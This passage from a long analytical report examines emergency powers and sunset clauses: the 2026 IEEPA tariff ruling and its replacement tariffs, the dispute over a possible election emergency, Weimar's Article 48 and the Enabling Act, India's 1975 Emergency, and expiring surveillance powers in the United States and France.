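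Only three of the six justices, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear words from Congress before accepting that it has delegated a power of great economic or political importance. The government sought an exception for emergency laws, arguing that their purpose is to give a president room to act. Roberts refused, citing Robert Jackson's old warning that emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies. The Court had already rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it stopped President Biden from using an emergency law to cancel $430 billion of student debt.

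Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that an ordinary reading of IEEPA was enough to decide the case, without the major questions doctrine. Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, counted them among six justices who would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs. In later cases, the doctrine may therefore do little to restrain a president who says that the threat comes from abroad.

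Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports and that Congress knew this in 1977. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, and a court had upheld it under the same words in the 1917 law. Kavanaugh also thought the majority's reading produced an absurd result, because a president could use IEEPA to block every import from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff.

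Roberts answered the dissent's best point by saying that tariffs differ in kind from the other powers because they raise money from American importers. That difference matters in an emergency law because a tariff, unlike an embargo, gives the president revenue that Congress has not voted for and a reason to keep the emergency going.

#### Getting a power back

Gorsuch argued in a separate opinion that once the Court reads a doubtful law as giving the president a power, "that power may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". Congress would need to pass a new law, which any president who likes the power will want to veto. Gorsuch thought Congress could sometimes use its control of spending as leverage, but he did not expect this to be easy. He also warned that if the government had won, a later president could have declared a climate emergency and put tariffs on petrol cars. Roberts,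 writing for three justices, similarly said that only a veto-proof majority in Congress could have restrained Trump if Trump's reading of IEEPA were right.

An article in Lawfare notes that Gorsuch's argument gives judges a principled reason to read grants of power to the president narrowly. But the argument helps only when a law is unclear. If Congress plainly gives a president a power and later regrets it, judges cannot return that power to Congress. The original wording of a pre-authorised power is therefore unusually important, because the legislature may not be able to change it later.

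#### Was there an emergency?

The Court did not decide whether there had been an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The challengers had argued that the tariffs did not deal with one. They had a reasonable case on trade, since the United States has run a trade deficit every year since the 1970s, and a threat that Trump called "persistent" is hard to describe as unusual. Kavanaugh dismissed the argument as insubstantial in a footnote, and the majority did not discuss it. The government maintained that courts could not review an emergency declaration.

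So the ruling limits what a president can do under IEEPA, but not his power to declare an emergency. Trump cancelled the tariffs by executive order on the day of the ruling. One of his IEEPA orders had threatened tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba. He dropped those tariffs but kept the Cuban emergency in force, according to the Leadership Now Project.

### A tariff with a 150-day limit

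Trump announced a replacement within hours. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets a president impose a surcharge of up to 15 percent on imports to deal with "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits, which arise, roughly, when a country pays more abroad than it takes in. The president does not have to declare a national emergency, but the surcharge ends after 150 days unless Congress extends it. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, no president had used the section before.

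Trump set the rate at 10 percent. The surcharge began at 12:01 a.m. on 24 February, the same minute customs officers stopped collecting the IEEPA tariffs, as White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* explains. Trump soon said he would raise the rate to the legal maximum of 15 percent, but he took no formal step to do so, according to the consultancy BRG.

Trump's party controlled both chambers, so an extension was at least possible. Even some of his allies were reluctant to write his tariffs into law, though, as Bloomberg Government's *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress's Problem* (2026) reported in February. In mid-July Fortune (2026) still thought an extension unlikely. Congress did not pass one, and the surcharge expired at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July, exactly on time, as the customs broker Shapiro records in *What Is Section 122?*

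Comparing these tariffs with those imposed under IEEPA provides an unusually clean test of default rules, because the president, the Congress and the broad policy were the same. The IEEPA tariffs continued by default, and the House helped keep them in force for a year by avoiding votes on them. When members avoided voting on the Section 122 tariffs, the tariffs lapsed, because expiry was the default under that law.

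But importers got little relief when the surcharge ended, because new tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent took effect the same day on goods from dozens of economies, according to Xinhua's *U.S. to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations* (2026). Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire* reported that they covered most American imports. The government imposed them under Section 301 of the same 1974 Act, which allows tariffs against countries whose practices unjustifiably burden American commerce. Section 301 tariffs can last much longer than 150 days.

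The administration also announced tariffs on Canadian goods under Section 338 of a 1930 law, according to S&P Global's *US trade policy is shifting from temporary tariffs to enduring leverage* (2026). Kavanaugh had predicted something like this, writing that other laws could support most of the same tariffs, so the Court had in essence decided that Trump "checked the wrong statutory box".

Sections 301 and 338 restrict the president more than IEEPA, under which Trump raised a tariff by 41 percentage points overnight. Section 301 requires officials to investigate a country's practices, consult its government and publish their findings, and Section 338 caps the tariff at 50 percent. Still, officials had planned the Section 301 investigations in February as a follow-up to the 150-day surcharge, and the new tariffs were ready on the day it ended. The time limit ended Trump's use of one power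 but not the policy, so legislators who put a strict time limit on an emergency power should check which other laws would let the government continue.

### The dispute over an election emergency

While the administration was changing the legal basis for its tariffs, Democrats were preparing for a possible emergency declaration over elections. In late February 2026, Democracy Docket, a voting-rights news site founded by a Democratic lawyer, reported that Trump's allies were circulating a draft executive order. It would declare a national emergency over alleged foreign interference and claim broad federal authority over how states run their elections. The congressional midterms were due on 3 November.

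Alex Padilla of California, the senior Democrat on the Senate Rules Committee, wrote to his colleagues that such an order might ban postal voting or remove people from the voter rolls. He attached a draft joint resolution to end any election emergency. Padilla planned to use the fast-track procedure to make every senator take a public position (Rivas, 2026, *Senate Dems aim to disrupt Trump bid to declare national emergency*). Trump could veto the resolution if it passed.

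The idea returned in August, when the broadcaster Wayne Allyn Root suggested changes to election rules and Trump seemed open to a national security emergency, according to Rhodes's *Donald Trump Signals National Security Emergency on November Midterms* (2026). Roll Call's *Top Dems, voting groups gear up for potential midterm 'emergency'* (2026) reported that by early September the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee was promising immediate legal action if Trump went ahead.

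The law gives a president very little power over elections, even in an emergency. Under the Constitution, the states run congressional elections, and Congress, but not the president, can change their rules. A declaration under the National Emergencies Act adds only the powers in the statutes that the president names, and Padilla argued that neither that Act nor IEEPA covers voting systems or access to the ballot. In *Despite President Trump's Claims of Foreign Election Interference* (2026), Dan Herman of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also found no constitutional basis for a takeover. Sean Morales-Doyle of the Brennan Center adds in *Trump Can't Use Emergency Powers to Interfere with Elections* (2026) that a president may not seize voting machines or send troops to polling places.

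All three oppose Trump, but the statutes seem to support them. The draft order probably dwelt on foreign interference because IEEPA requires a foreign threat. In 2018 Trump declared an IEEPA emergency over foreign interference in elections, and President Biden kept it in force. That emergency allows sanctions on foreigners who meddle in American elections, but it does not let a president decide which Americans may vote by post.

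Timing is a bigger problem than the text of the law. If Trump had declared an election emergency on 19 October and a senator had introduced Padilla's resolution the same day, the committee's 15 days would have run out on election day. The ARTICLE ONE Act's 30-day limit would also have come too late. An emergency that does its damage in two weeks can be over before any legislature has to vote on it, leaving the courts as the remaining check.

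Judges can block an order within days, and they had already blocked much of an earlier Trump order on elections. At the end of September, when Trump had still not declared an emergency, voting-rights advocates agreed that declaring one would be plainly unconstitutional but worried that it could still suppress voting (Cohen, 2026, *Could Trump take over voting by declaring a 'national emergency'?*). Striking down an unlawful order after an election does not restore the votes of people who stayed at home because of it.

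## Germany in 1933 and India in 1975: consent given while opponents were in jail

In Germany in 1933 and India in 1975, the legislature voted on emergency rule within weeks of its start and approved it by a large majority. Both governments had already jailed some of the members who would have voted no. Lawmakers later rewrote both countries' emergency rules with those votes in mind.

### Article 48 and the power to dissolve parliament

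Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution set up an elected parliament, the Reichstag, and a separately elected president. Article 48, translated in Consider the Source NY's *Document 3*, let the president take whatever measures were necessary when public order and security were "seriously disturbed or endangered". He could use the army and temporarily suspend seven basic rights, covering personal liberty, the home, private letters, speech, assembly, association and property.

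The president had to inform the Reichstag of any emergency measure without delay and cancel it if the Reichstag told him to. The Reichstag could demand this by a simple majority, and the president had no veto. On paper, the Reichstag therefore had more control over emergencies than the US Congress has had since 1985.

Friedrich Ebert, the first president and a Social Democrat, used Article 48 well over a hundred times. The source collection German History in Documents and Images records that he issued decrees to protect the republic after right-wing terrorists murdered the politicians Matthias Erzberger in 1921 and Walther Rathenau in 1922. He used the article again in 1923, during hyperinflation, Communist risings and Hitler's failed putsch in Munich. The republic survived, and ordinary parliamentary government resumed.

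The weak point was Article 25, which let the president dissolve the Reichstag, with an election to follow within 60 days. In July 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who had no majority, lost a vote on his budget measures, and President Paul von Hindenburg put them into force by decree. The Reichstag voted 236 to 222 to cancel the decrees. Brüning then produced an order dissolving the chamber, and eight days later, with no Reichstag sitting to object, the government issued a revised decree. The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 in the election that followed.

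After that, the Social Democrats stopped voting to cancel Brüning's decrees, because they feared that another election would help the Nazis even more. The decrees now stayed in force mainly because of the threat to dissolve parliament. The president issued five emergency decrees in 1930 and about sixty in 1932, while the number of ordinary laws fell from 98 to 5.

In September 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen brought the Reichstag a dissolution order. The openly stated reason was the danger that members would cancel an emergency decree. Hermann Göring, the Nazi who presided over the chamber, ignored the order and held the vote, which Papen lost by 512 to 42. The government treated the result as void. Members could still legally cancel a decree, but they could expect to lose their seats if they did.

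### The Reichstag Fire Decree

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 and dissolved the Reichstag again two days later. On 27 February, six days before the election, a fire gutted the Reichstag building, and police arrested a Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, inside. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended all seven rights "until further notice". Its stated purpose was to defend the state against Communist violence. The decree also let the national government take over the governments of the German states.

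The decree had no end date and stayed in force until 1945. Only the Reichstag could have made the president cancel it, and once more no Reichstag was sitting. Police arrested thousands of Communists over the following weeks and held them without trial.

### The Enabling Act and its expiry date

The Nazis and their conservative allies won 340 of the 647 seats on 5 March. That was enough to pass ordinary laws, but Hitler wanted the cabinet to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. This change required two thirds of the members to be present and two thirds of those present to vote for it.

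The Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act on 23 March 1933 in a Berlin opera house, with Nazi stormtroopers in the building. All 81 Communist deputies were absent because they were in custody, in hiding or abroad. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 26 were missing, several of them under arrest. Even so, the coalition was 31 votes short, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted*, and Hitler had to bargain with the Catholic Centre Party. He gave its leaders assurances about the churches and the courts and promised to confirm them in a letter, which never came. The government also had the chamber's rules changed to count members who stayed away without permission as present, so opponents could no longer stop the bill by walking out.

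The Enabling Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. The 444 votes were more than two thirds of all 647 seats, so they would have been enough even in a full chamber. But the arrests removed the Centre Party's power to block the Act alone. Without the Centre, the bill would have had about 370 votes, short of the 432 needed if all members had voted. With opponents absent, only 538 members voted, which lowered the requirement to 359.

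The Act had a strict sunset clause. Article 5, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Law to Remove the Distress of the People and the State*, said the Act would end on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced the present one. Members had seen such clauses work with the two enabling acts the Reichstag passed during the crisis of 1923. One lapsed when the governing coalition changed, and the other expired on its date in February 1924. Hitler also assured the chamber that he expected to use the new powers only in emergencies.

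The cabinet was soon making nearly all the laws. One of them, of 14 July 1933, outlawed every party except the Nazis, which left nobody in the Reichstag who would vote against an extension. The Reichstag extended the Act in 1937 and 1939, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Adolf Hitler at the Lectern in the Kroll Opera House*. Hitler extended it by decree in May 1943. *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey, 1992) has a chapter of documents on each of the three extensions. The Allied occupation authorities repealed the Act on 20 September 1945, according to Brief History.

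The other limits failed sooner. Alfred Hugenberg, who led the conservative partners, left the cabinet in June 1933, and the government carried on as if the clause about a new cabinet did not apply. The Act also protected the upper house and the powers of the president, but by August 1934 Hitler had abolished the upper house and taken over the president's powers.

The Enabling Act was due to expire in 1937 unless renewed, which is the default reformers usually want. But an expiry date only gives a legislature another chance to refuse, and well before 1937 the Act had let Hitler remove everyone who might have refused.

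### Did Article 48 destroy the republic?

A common account blames Article 48 for the fall of German democracy. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* argues that overuse of the article "prepared the way for Adolf Hitler" and turned a remedy for emergencies into a crutch for authoritarian elites.

German historians have argued since the 1950s about the role of rule by decree in the fall of the Weimar Republic. Werner Conze held that the parties could no longer govern together by 1930, so rule by decree filled a gap they had left. Karl Dietrich Bracher answered that presidential rule was itself a stage in the republic's destruction, because it freed the parties from having to compromise and moved power to a small circle around Hindenburg.

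Bracher's argument seems stronger for 1930. A coalition with a clear majority of seats governed until that March, when it broke up over unemployment insurance. Hindenburg's advisers had already spent months planning a government without the Social Democrats, which they could do because Article 48 was available.

Conze's argument is much stronger for 1932. In that July's election, the Nazis won 230 of the Reichstag's 608 seats and the Communists won 89, giving parties that wanted to abolish the republic a majority. They could agree to reject Papen's decree, as they did in September, but they could not have agreed on a government to replace his. Removing Article 48 from the constitution would not have produced a democratic majority.

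The Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act were separate laws, which the common account also confuses. The decree rested on Article 48 and made it easier for the police to arrest Communist deputies and keep them out of the Reichstag. The Enabling Act was a constitutional amendment, so Hitler needed a two-thirds vote to pass it. Article 48 probably sped up the republic's collapse, but it had also helped to save the republic in 1923, when the president and most of parliament still wanted the republic to survive.

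### India: an emergency for "internal disturbance"

In 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had a large majority in parliament but faced mass protests over corruption and prices, led by Jayaprakash Narayan, a veteran of the independence movement. On 12 June a judge in Allahabad ruled that she had misused government machinery in her 1971 election campaign and disqualified her from elected office for six years. The Supreme Court let her stay as prime minister during her appeal but barred her from voting in parliament, according to the Indian government's chronology, *The Emergency in India* (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

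Article 352 of India's constitution allowed an emergency on three grounds: war, external aggression or "internal disturbance". On the night of 25 June, Gandhi asked President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed to declare one on the third ground. Ahmed signed the proclamation and then, according to *The Emergency Package* (Prakash, 2020), "swallowed a tranquilizer and went to bed". Gandhi's cabinet heard about the emergency the next morning.

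An emergency from the 1971 war with Pakistan was still in force, and the government also had other powers. Police made the first arrests under the Maintenance of Internal Security Act (MISA), which allowed detention without trial. Officials in Delhi had insisted on MISA because it would keep the courts out, according to a Scroll.in account of the night. The police arrested Narayan and most of the leading opposition politicians, including three future prime ministers: Morarji Desai, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Chandra Shekhar, a dissident in Gandhi's own Congress party.

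From 26 June, editors had to get a censor's approval before they published anything. In the first days, the authorities cut the electricity to newspaper offices in Delhi. Officials later sorted newspapers into "friendly", "neutral" and "hostile".

### How parliament approved it

India's constitution gave parliament two months to approve the proclamation. Once approved, the proclamation could run indefinitely without another vote. Both houses met in late July, and the government first had them suspend questions to ministers and all business introduced by ordinary members.

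Krishan Kant, a Congress member, spoke against his own government in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha. "Many of our dear colleagues are missing from these benches," he said, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Statutory Resolution Seeking Approval of the Proclamation of Emergency* (1975). He pointed out that the police had made their arrests under MISA before anyone announced an emergency, so the government already had the powers it needed to deal with a conspiracy. He also warned that a government that silences the press cuts off its own information. One supporter of the emergency openly told the house, "We have gagged the voice of the Opposition" (Rajya Sabha, *Resolution seeking approval of Proclamation of Emergency*, 1975).

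The minister Jagjivan Ram defended the detentions in the Lok Sabha, the lower house. He argued that opponents could have kept spreading their propaganda if they were put on trial, so it was better to hold them without trial. The debate lasted more than 14 hours, but few Indians outside the building could follow it because the chief censor had told newspapers and state radio that they could name the opposition speakers but not report their speeches. Ram's speech got full coverage.

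The Rajya Sabha approved the emergency by 136 votes to 33 on 22 July, and the Lok Sabha by 336 to 59 the next day. Most of the opposition then walked out of both houses. Tridib Chaudhuri told the Lok Sabha that it was "in no position to discharge the function of a free and democratic Parliament", according to the Lok Sabha's *Statutory Resolution re: Approval of Proclamation of Emergency* (1975).

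Gandhi would have won the vote without any arrests, since the 336 votes in favour were well over half of a house of about 520. The detentions and censorship kept the public from hearing the case against the emergency and showed Congress members what might happen to dissenters. Ram himself resigned and joined the opposition in February 1977, once an election was coming, so it is hard to believe that all 336 votes were sincere.

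### Closing the courts

As soon as the opposition had left the chamber, the Lok Sabha took up the 38th Amendment, which stopped courts from reviewing the proclamation. The 39th, passed in August, took disputes over the prime minister's election away from the courts while her appeal was pending. In 1976 the 42nd barred judges from reviewing constitutional amendments and lengthened parliament's term from five years to six. Parliament had already postponed the election due that spring.

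The Supreme Court also sided with the government, which had suspended the right to go to court to enforce the right to life and liberty. In April 1976 the judges ruled four to one, with Justice H. R. Khanna dissenting, that a detainee could not challenge even an unlawful detention.

After the emergency, a commission under J. C. Shah, a former chief justice, found that officials had held nearly 35,000 people in preventive detention. Arrests under other emergency rules bring the total to about 111,000, according to Republic World (2023). The commission also found that the government had forced 25,962 public employees to retire early.

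The commission reported that doctors performed about 10.7 million sterilisations in two years, against a target of 6.7 million, in a campaign to slow population growth. Some states denied rations, housing, jobs or medical care to people who had more than two or three children and refused the operation. A minister confirmed to parliament that the commission had received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people, according to NewsDrum's *Over 1.07 cr sterilised during Emergency, exceeding target of 67.4 lakh*. The campaign had little to do with the "internal disturbance" that parliament had voted on.

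### The election that ended it

No legal deadline forced Gandhi to end the emergency. In January 1977 she called an election, apparently expecting to win. She lost heavily to the Janata Party, an alliance of her opponents, and the government revoked the emergency on 21 March.

The time limit on section 16A of MISA worked well. The section let officials hold people without telling them why, but only while the emergency lasted. They were holding 20,446 people under it in January 1977. The new home minister reported in the Rajya Sabha's *Statement by Minister re. Detention during Emergency* (1977) that everyone held under the section went free when the emergency ended and it lapsed. But four days later, 6,851 people were still detained under the ordinary parts of the same Act.

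Almost nobody answered for the abuses. Parliament set up special courts in 1979, but the Janata government fell that summer and Gandhi returned to power in January 1980. According to a summary published with the Shah Commission's final report, no trials took place, and her government tried to recall printed copies of the report.

### How the two countries repaired their laws

West Germany's constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, removed Article 48 and made it much harder to dissolve parliament. It also stopped hostile parties from bringing down a chancellor unless they could agree on a successor, which the majority of 1932 could not have done. In May 1968 the lower house, the Bundestag, passed rules for a wartime emergency by 384 votes to 100, although tens of thousands of people had marched against them, many with 1933 in mind.

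India repaired its emergency rules through the 44th Amendment, which the Janata government introduced in 1978. The law minister, Shanti Bhushan (1978), wrote in *The Constitution (Forty-fourth Amendment)* that recent experience had shown that a "transient majority" could take away basic rights. The new emergency rules took effect in June 1979.

| | Weimar, Article 48 | Germany since 1968 | India in 1975 | India since 1979 |
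| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Serious danger to public order | Armed attack, or an imminent one | War, external aggression or internal disturbance | War, external aggression or armed rebellion |
| Who starts it | President, with a minister's signature | Bundestag by two thirds of votes cast, with the upper house's consent | President, on the prime minister's advice | President, after a written cabinet decision |
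| Votes needed to keep it going | None | None | One simple majority in each house within two months | Two thirds of votes cast in each house within one month, then every six months |
| Who in parliament can end it | Reichstag, by simple majority | Both houses, by simple majority | Nobody | Lower house, by simple majority |

The German rules are meant to ensure that some kind of parliament always exists. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence, the formal name for the wartime emergency. If its members cannot meet, a Joint Committee of 48 takes their place. The Bundestag supplies 32 of them in proportion to party strength, each of the 16 states supplies one, and none may belong to the federal government. The committee can declare the emergency and pass laws, but it cannot change the Basic Law, and the full parliament can repeal whatever it passes. The Constitutional Court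 keeps working throughout.

One risk is that the committee itself decides, by a two-thirds majority, that the Bundestag cannot meet. Nobody knows how well this would work in a crisis, because Germany has never declared a state of defence. The emergency also continues until legislators vote to end it, although this takes only ordinary majorities and the president cannot veto the decision.

India's amendment addresses the events of 1975 almost one by one. The president can now proclaim an emergency only with the cabinet's written approval, not on the prime minister's advice alone. Under Article 352, as reproduced in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Emergency Provisions*, a tenth of the Lok Sabha's members can force a special sitting within 14 days to vote on ending the emergency. The government can no longer suspend the right to go to court over life and liberty. The amendment also restored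 court review of the proclamation and guaranteed the media's right to report on parliament.

The special majority would not have stopped Gandhi, who won 85 percent of the votes cast in the Lok Sabha (336 to 59) and 80 percent in the Rajya Sabha. Six-monthly renewals would have required three more votes before the 1977 election, but she would almost certainly have won those too, since the Lok Sabha passed the 42nd Amendment in November 1976 by 366 to 4. Legislatures can renew emergencies readily even when none of their members have been jailed, as Hungary's and El Salvador's have done. The narrower trigger and the protection of liberty would probably have helped more, if judges had been willing to enforce them. Several of India's High Courts sided with detainees, but the Supreme Court overruled them in 1976.

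Both countries also left open the gap that the Enabling Act exposed. To approve an emergency, each requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. A government that jails a third of the chamber therefore still needs fewer votes, though never fewer than a majority of all members. Requiring two thirds of all members, as Germany does for amending the Basic Law, would keep the threshold fixed regardless of arrests. But that rule has a serious drawback in an emergency, because an attack that killed or scattered members could make the required number impossible to reach.

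Later Indian governments weakened the 44th Amendment's safeguards in two ways. The amendment let the government choose when each part would take effect, and no government has ever brought into force the part that would have limited preventive detention to two months unless a board led by a serving judge found good reason for more. In 1988, during an insurgency in Punjab, Rajiv Gandhi's government used its large majority to amend the constitution again and bring back "internal disturbance" as a ground for an emergency in that state. The power was limited to two years. The government never used it, and the next government repealed it early.

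## Sunset clauses in practice: the Patriot Act, France's state of emergency and Britain's Coronavirus Act

The Enabling Act's expiry date failed because Hitler had removed everyone who might have refused to extend it. An expiry date should work better where opponents are free to argue and vote. The United States after September 2001, France after the Paris attacks of 2015 and Britain at the start of the Covid pandemic put expiry dates on powers they adopted in a hurry. The American powers were surveillance powers that did not depend on a declared emergency, but they have the longest record of renewals.

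Gersen (2007) shows in *Temporary Legislation* that the case for expiry by default is as old as the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would make legislators take a public position again and give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. In the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry warned that if a law had no end date, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. Congress has had this problem with ending emergencies since 1985. But Gersen also notes that temporary laws may be easier to pass, and that legislators may examine them less closely when renewing them.

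### The Patriot Act

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (2006) lists them. Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones. Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to order anyone to hand over "any tangible thing" for a terrorism or spying investigation. Before 2001 the FBI could use this procedure only to get records from transport companies, hotels, storage firms and car rental firms. In 2004 Congress added a temporary "lone wolf" rule, which let agents watch a foreign terrorist without showing a link to any group.

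Other parts of the Act had no end date, including one that let police search a home secretly and tell the owner later. The 16 temporary sections, a little oddly, included one that let people sue the government for deliberately misusing wiretaps, so this safeguard would have expired along with the powers it was supposed to check.

Congress could not agree on a renewal by the end of 2005, so it postponed the expiry date twice, first to 3 February and then to 10 March 2006. It then made 14 of the 16 sections permanent, as Yeh and Doyle (2006) explain in *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. Only Sections 206 and 215 and the lone wolf rule kept an expiry date, which became 31 December 2009.

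Members with doubts got new safeguards in return. Anyone who received a Section 215 order could now challenge it before a judge and, after a year, could also challenge the accompanying gag order. A senior FBI official had to approve requests for library, medical or gun-sale records. Congress also ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of its surveillance powers and of national security letters, which are demands for customer records that the FBI can send without a judge's approval. The power to send these letters was not due to expire, but the deadline for the other sections gave Congress an occasion to reform it. In March 2007 the inspector general reported that FBI agents had repeatedly broken the rules on the letters and that the bureau had undercounted the letters in its reports to Congress.

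The deadlines did much less to expose the most important use of Section 215. From 2006, the government used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, as Edward Liu describes in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (2021). The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. Congress extended the three provisions four more times between December 2009 and May 2011, once in a defence spending act and twice for three months or less. The public did not know about the bulk programme during these debates.

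Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed in June 2013 that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The judges rejected the argument that Congress had approved it by renewing the section, since the public and many members had not known about it. Section 215 and two other provisions expired on 1 June 2015 because the Senate could not agree in time on either a plain extension or a reform.

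Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. It restored the provisions until December 2019 but required the government to name a specific person, account, address or device when it asked for records. It banned orders covering a whole zip code or phone company. In terrorism cases, the Act let the government get the call records of a suspect's number and of the numbers in contact with it. The NSA had trouble running even this smaller scheme. In 2018 it deleted three years of records after finding that phone companies had sent it data it had no right to receive.

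The Just Security article *Sunsets Need Sunshine* argues that the 2015 reform needed both the sunset and Snowden's leaks. Congress had already renewed Section 215 seven times, so the deadline alone was not enough. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets* defends the deadline by pointing out that two years passed between the leaks and the law. Without a deadline, the debate could have gone on for longer and Congress might have left the programme alone. Both articles seem right. Supporters of the programme could not simply wait for attention to fade, because they needed a majority by 1 June.

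The provisions expired more quietly on 15 March 2020, after one more three-month extension, as Covid was closing much of the country. The House had passed a renewal four days earlier, and the Senate passed an amended version in May. The House asked for talks on the differences, but nothing further happened. As Liu explains, the law went back to its October 2001 wording, so the FBI could ask for only four types of business records. But the expired powers still applied to investigations that had begun, and offences that had taken place, before the expiry date. The change was therefore gradual, which may be one reason Congress felt so little pressure to reverse it.

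Berman (2013) is more pessimistic in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*. She argues that supporters of sunsets wrongly assume the crisis atmosphere will have passed by the expiry date, and that they underestimate how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy. A sunset also makes a harsh law easier to pass, because doubtful legislators vote for it believing they can correct it later, and if they never do, the sunset has made things worse. The events of 2015 and 2020, after Berman wrote, are real counterexamples to her claim that correction does not come, but the 14 sections that became permanent at the first serious review fit her argument well.

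### Section 702 in 2026

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. The government estimates it had 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies get that message too, and the FBI can search the collected data for an American's messages without a warrant. Congress has set an end date each time it has renewed the section.

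The April 2024 renewal of Section 702 shows that a deadline can help members of Congress win tighter limits on a power, but in a law that also expands it. In *One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the section, credits the renewal with more than 50 reforms. The law wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searches about Americans into statute. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), though much of that fall came before the new law. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Congress that the true number could be much higher because the FBI had failed to track all its searches (Goitein, 2026). She also objected that the 2024 law had greatly widened the range of companies that the government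 could force to help.

The next deadline was 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted an 18-month extension with no changes. The House rejected that and a five-year renewal, and Congress passed a ten-day extension instead, Michigan Public (2026) reported. PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (2026) reports that the Senate approved this extension by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. At the end of April the House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Both chambers then moved the deadline to 12 June, the House by 261 votes to 111.

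By June, Congress no longer had the votes to extend Section 702. In the spring Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist who ran a housing agency, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support for the section collapsed, Sledge writes in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block an extension, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House failed to pass a short extension on 11 June and left for recess, Roll Call reported in *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day.

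The sunset let Congress respond to a change in who would be using the power, because opponents only had to withhold their votes.

But the surveillance continued. The court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, and by law existing orders stay in force until they expire. Companies must still comply with these orders and are still legally protected when they do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, Michigan Public (2026) reported in June. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

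This grace period partly answers the worry that a sunset may remove a vital power overnight. It also lets legislators put off the hard vote, since nothing visible happens on the expiry date. On 6 June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for an executive order to be drafted, "if necessary", to fill the gap left by the lapse. Such an order would need no vote in Congress and might have no end date.

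After the November elections, members of both parties tried to restore Section 702 before a new Congress with Democratic majorities met in January. One plan was to put it in the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) criticised this plan, and more than 25 civil society groups objected that members would have no proper debate or separate vote. The question was still open on 18 November. Supporters say that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on information from Section 702. That is a serious reason to restore it, but not to avoid a vote on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages.

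### France: six extensions in two years

France's emergency law has a much shorter deadline. Under an Act of 3 April 1955, passed during the Algerian war, the cabinet can declare a state of emergency, which ends after 12 days unless parliament passes a law to extend it. On the night of 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande declared an emergency within hours. The prefects, who represent the state in each part of France, could order searches of homes by day or night without a judge's warrant. The interior minister could order people to stay in a particular town, spend up to 12 hours a day at home and report to the police three times a day.

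Parliament extended the emergency six times. The votes below are those of the National Assembly, the lower house, which has 577 members.

| Vote | Main occasion | Extended for | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2015 | Paris attacks | 3 months | 551 | 6 |
| February 2016 | Continuing threat | 3 months | 212 | 31 |
| May 2016 | European football championship and Tour de France | 2 months | 46 | 20 |
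| July 2016 | Attack in Nice | 6 months | 489 | 26 |
| December 2016 | Elections of 2017 | Until 15 July 2017 | 288 | 32 |
| July 2017 | Time to pass a new security law | Until 1 November 2017 | 137 | 13 |

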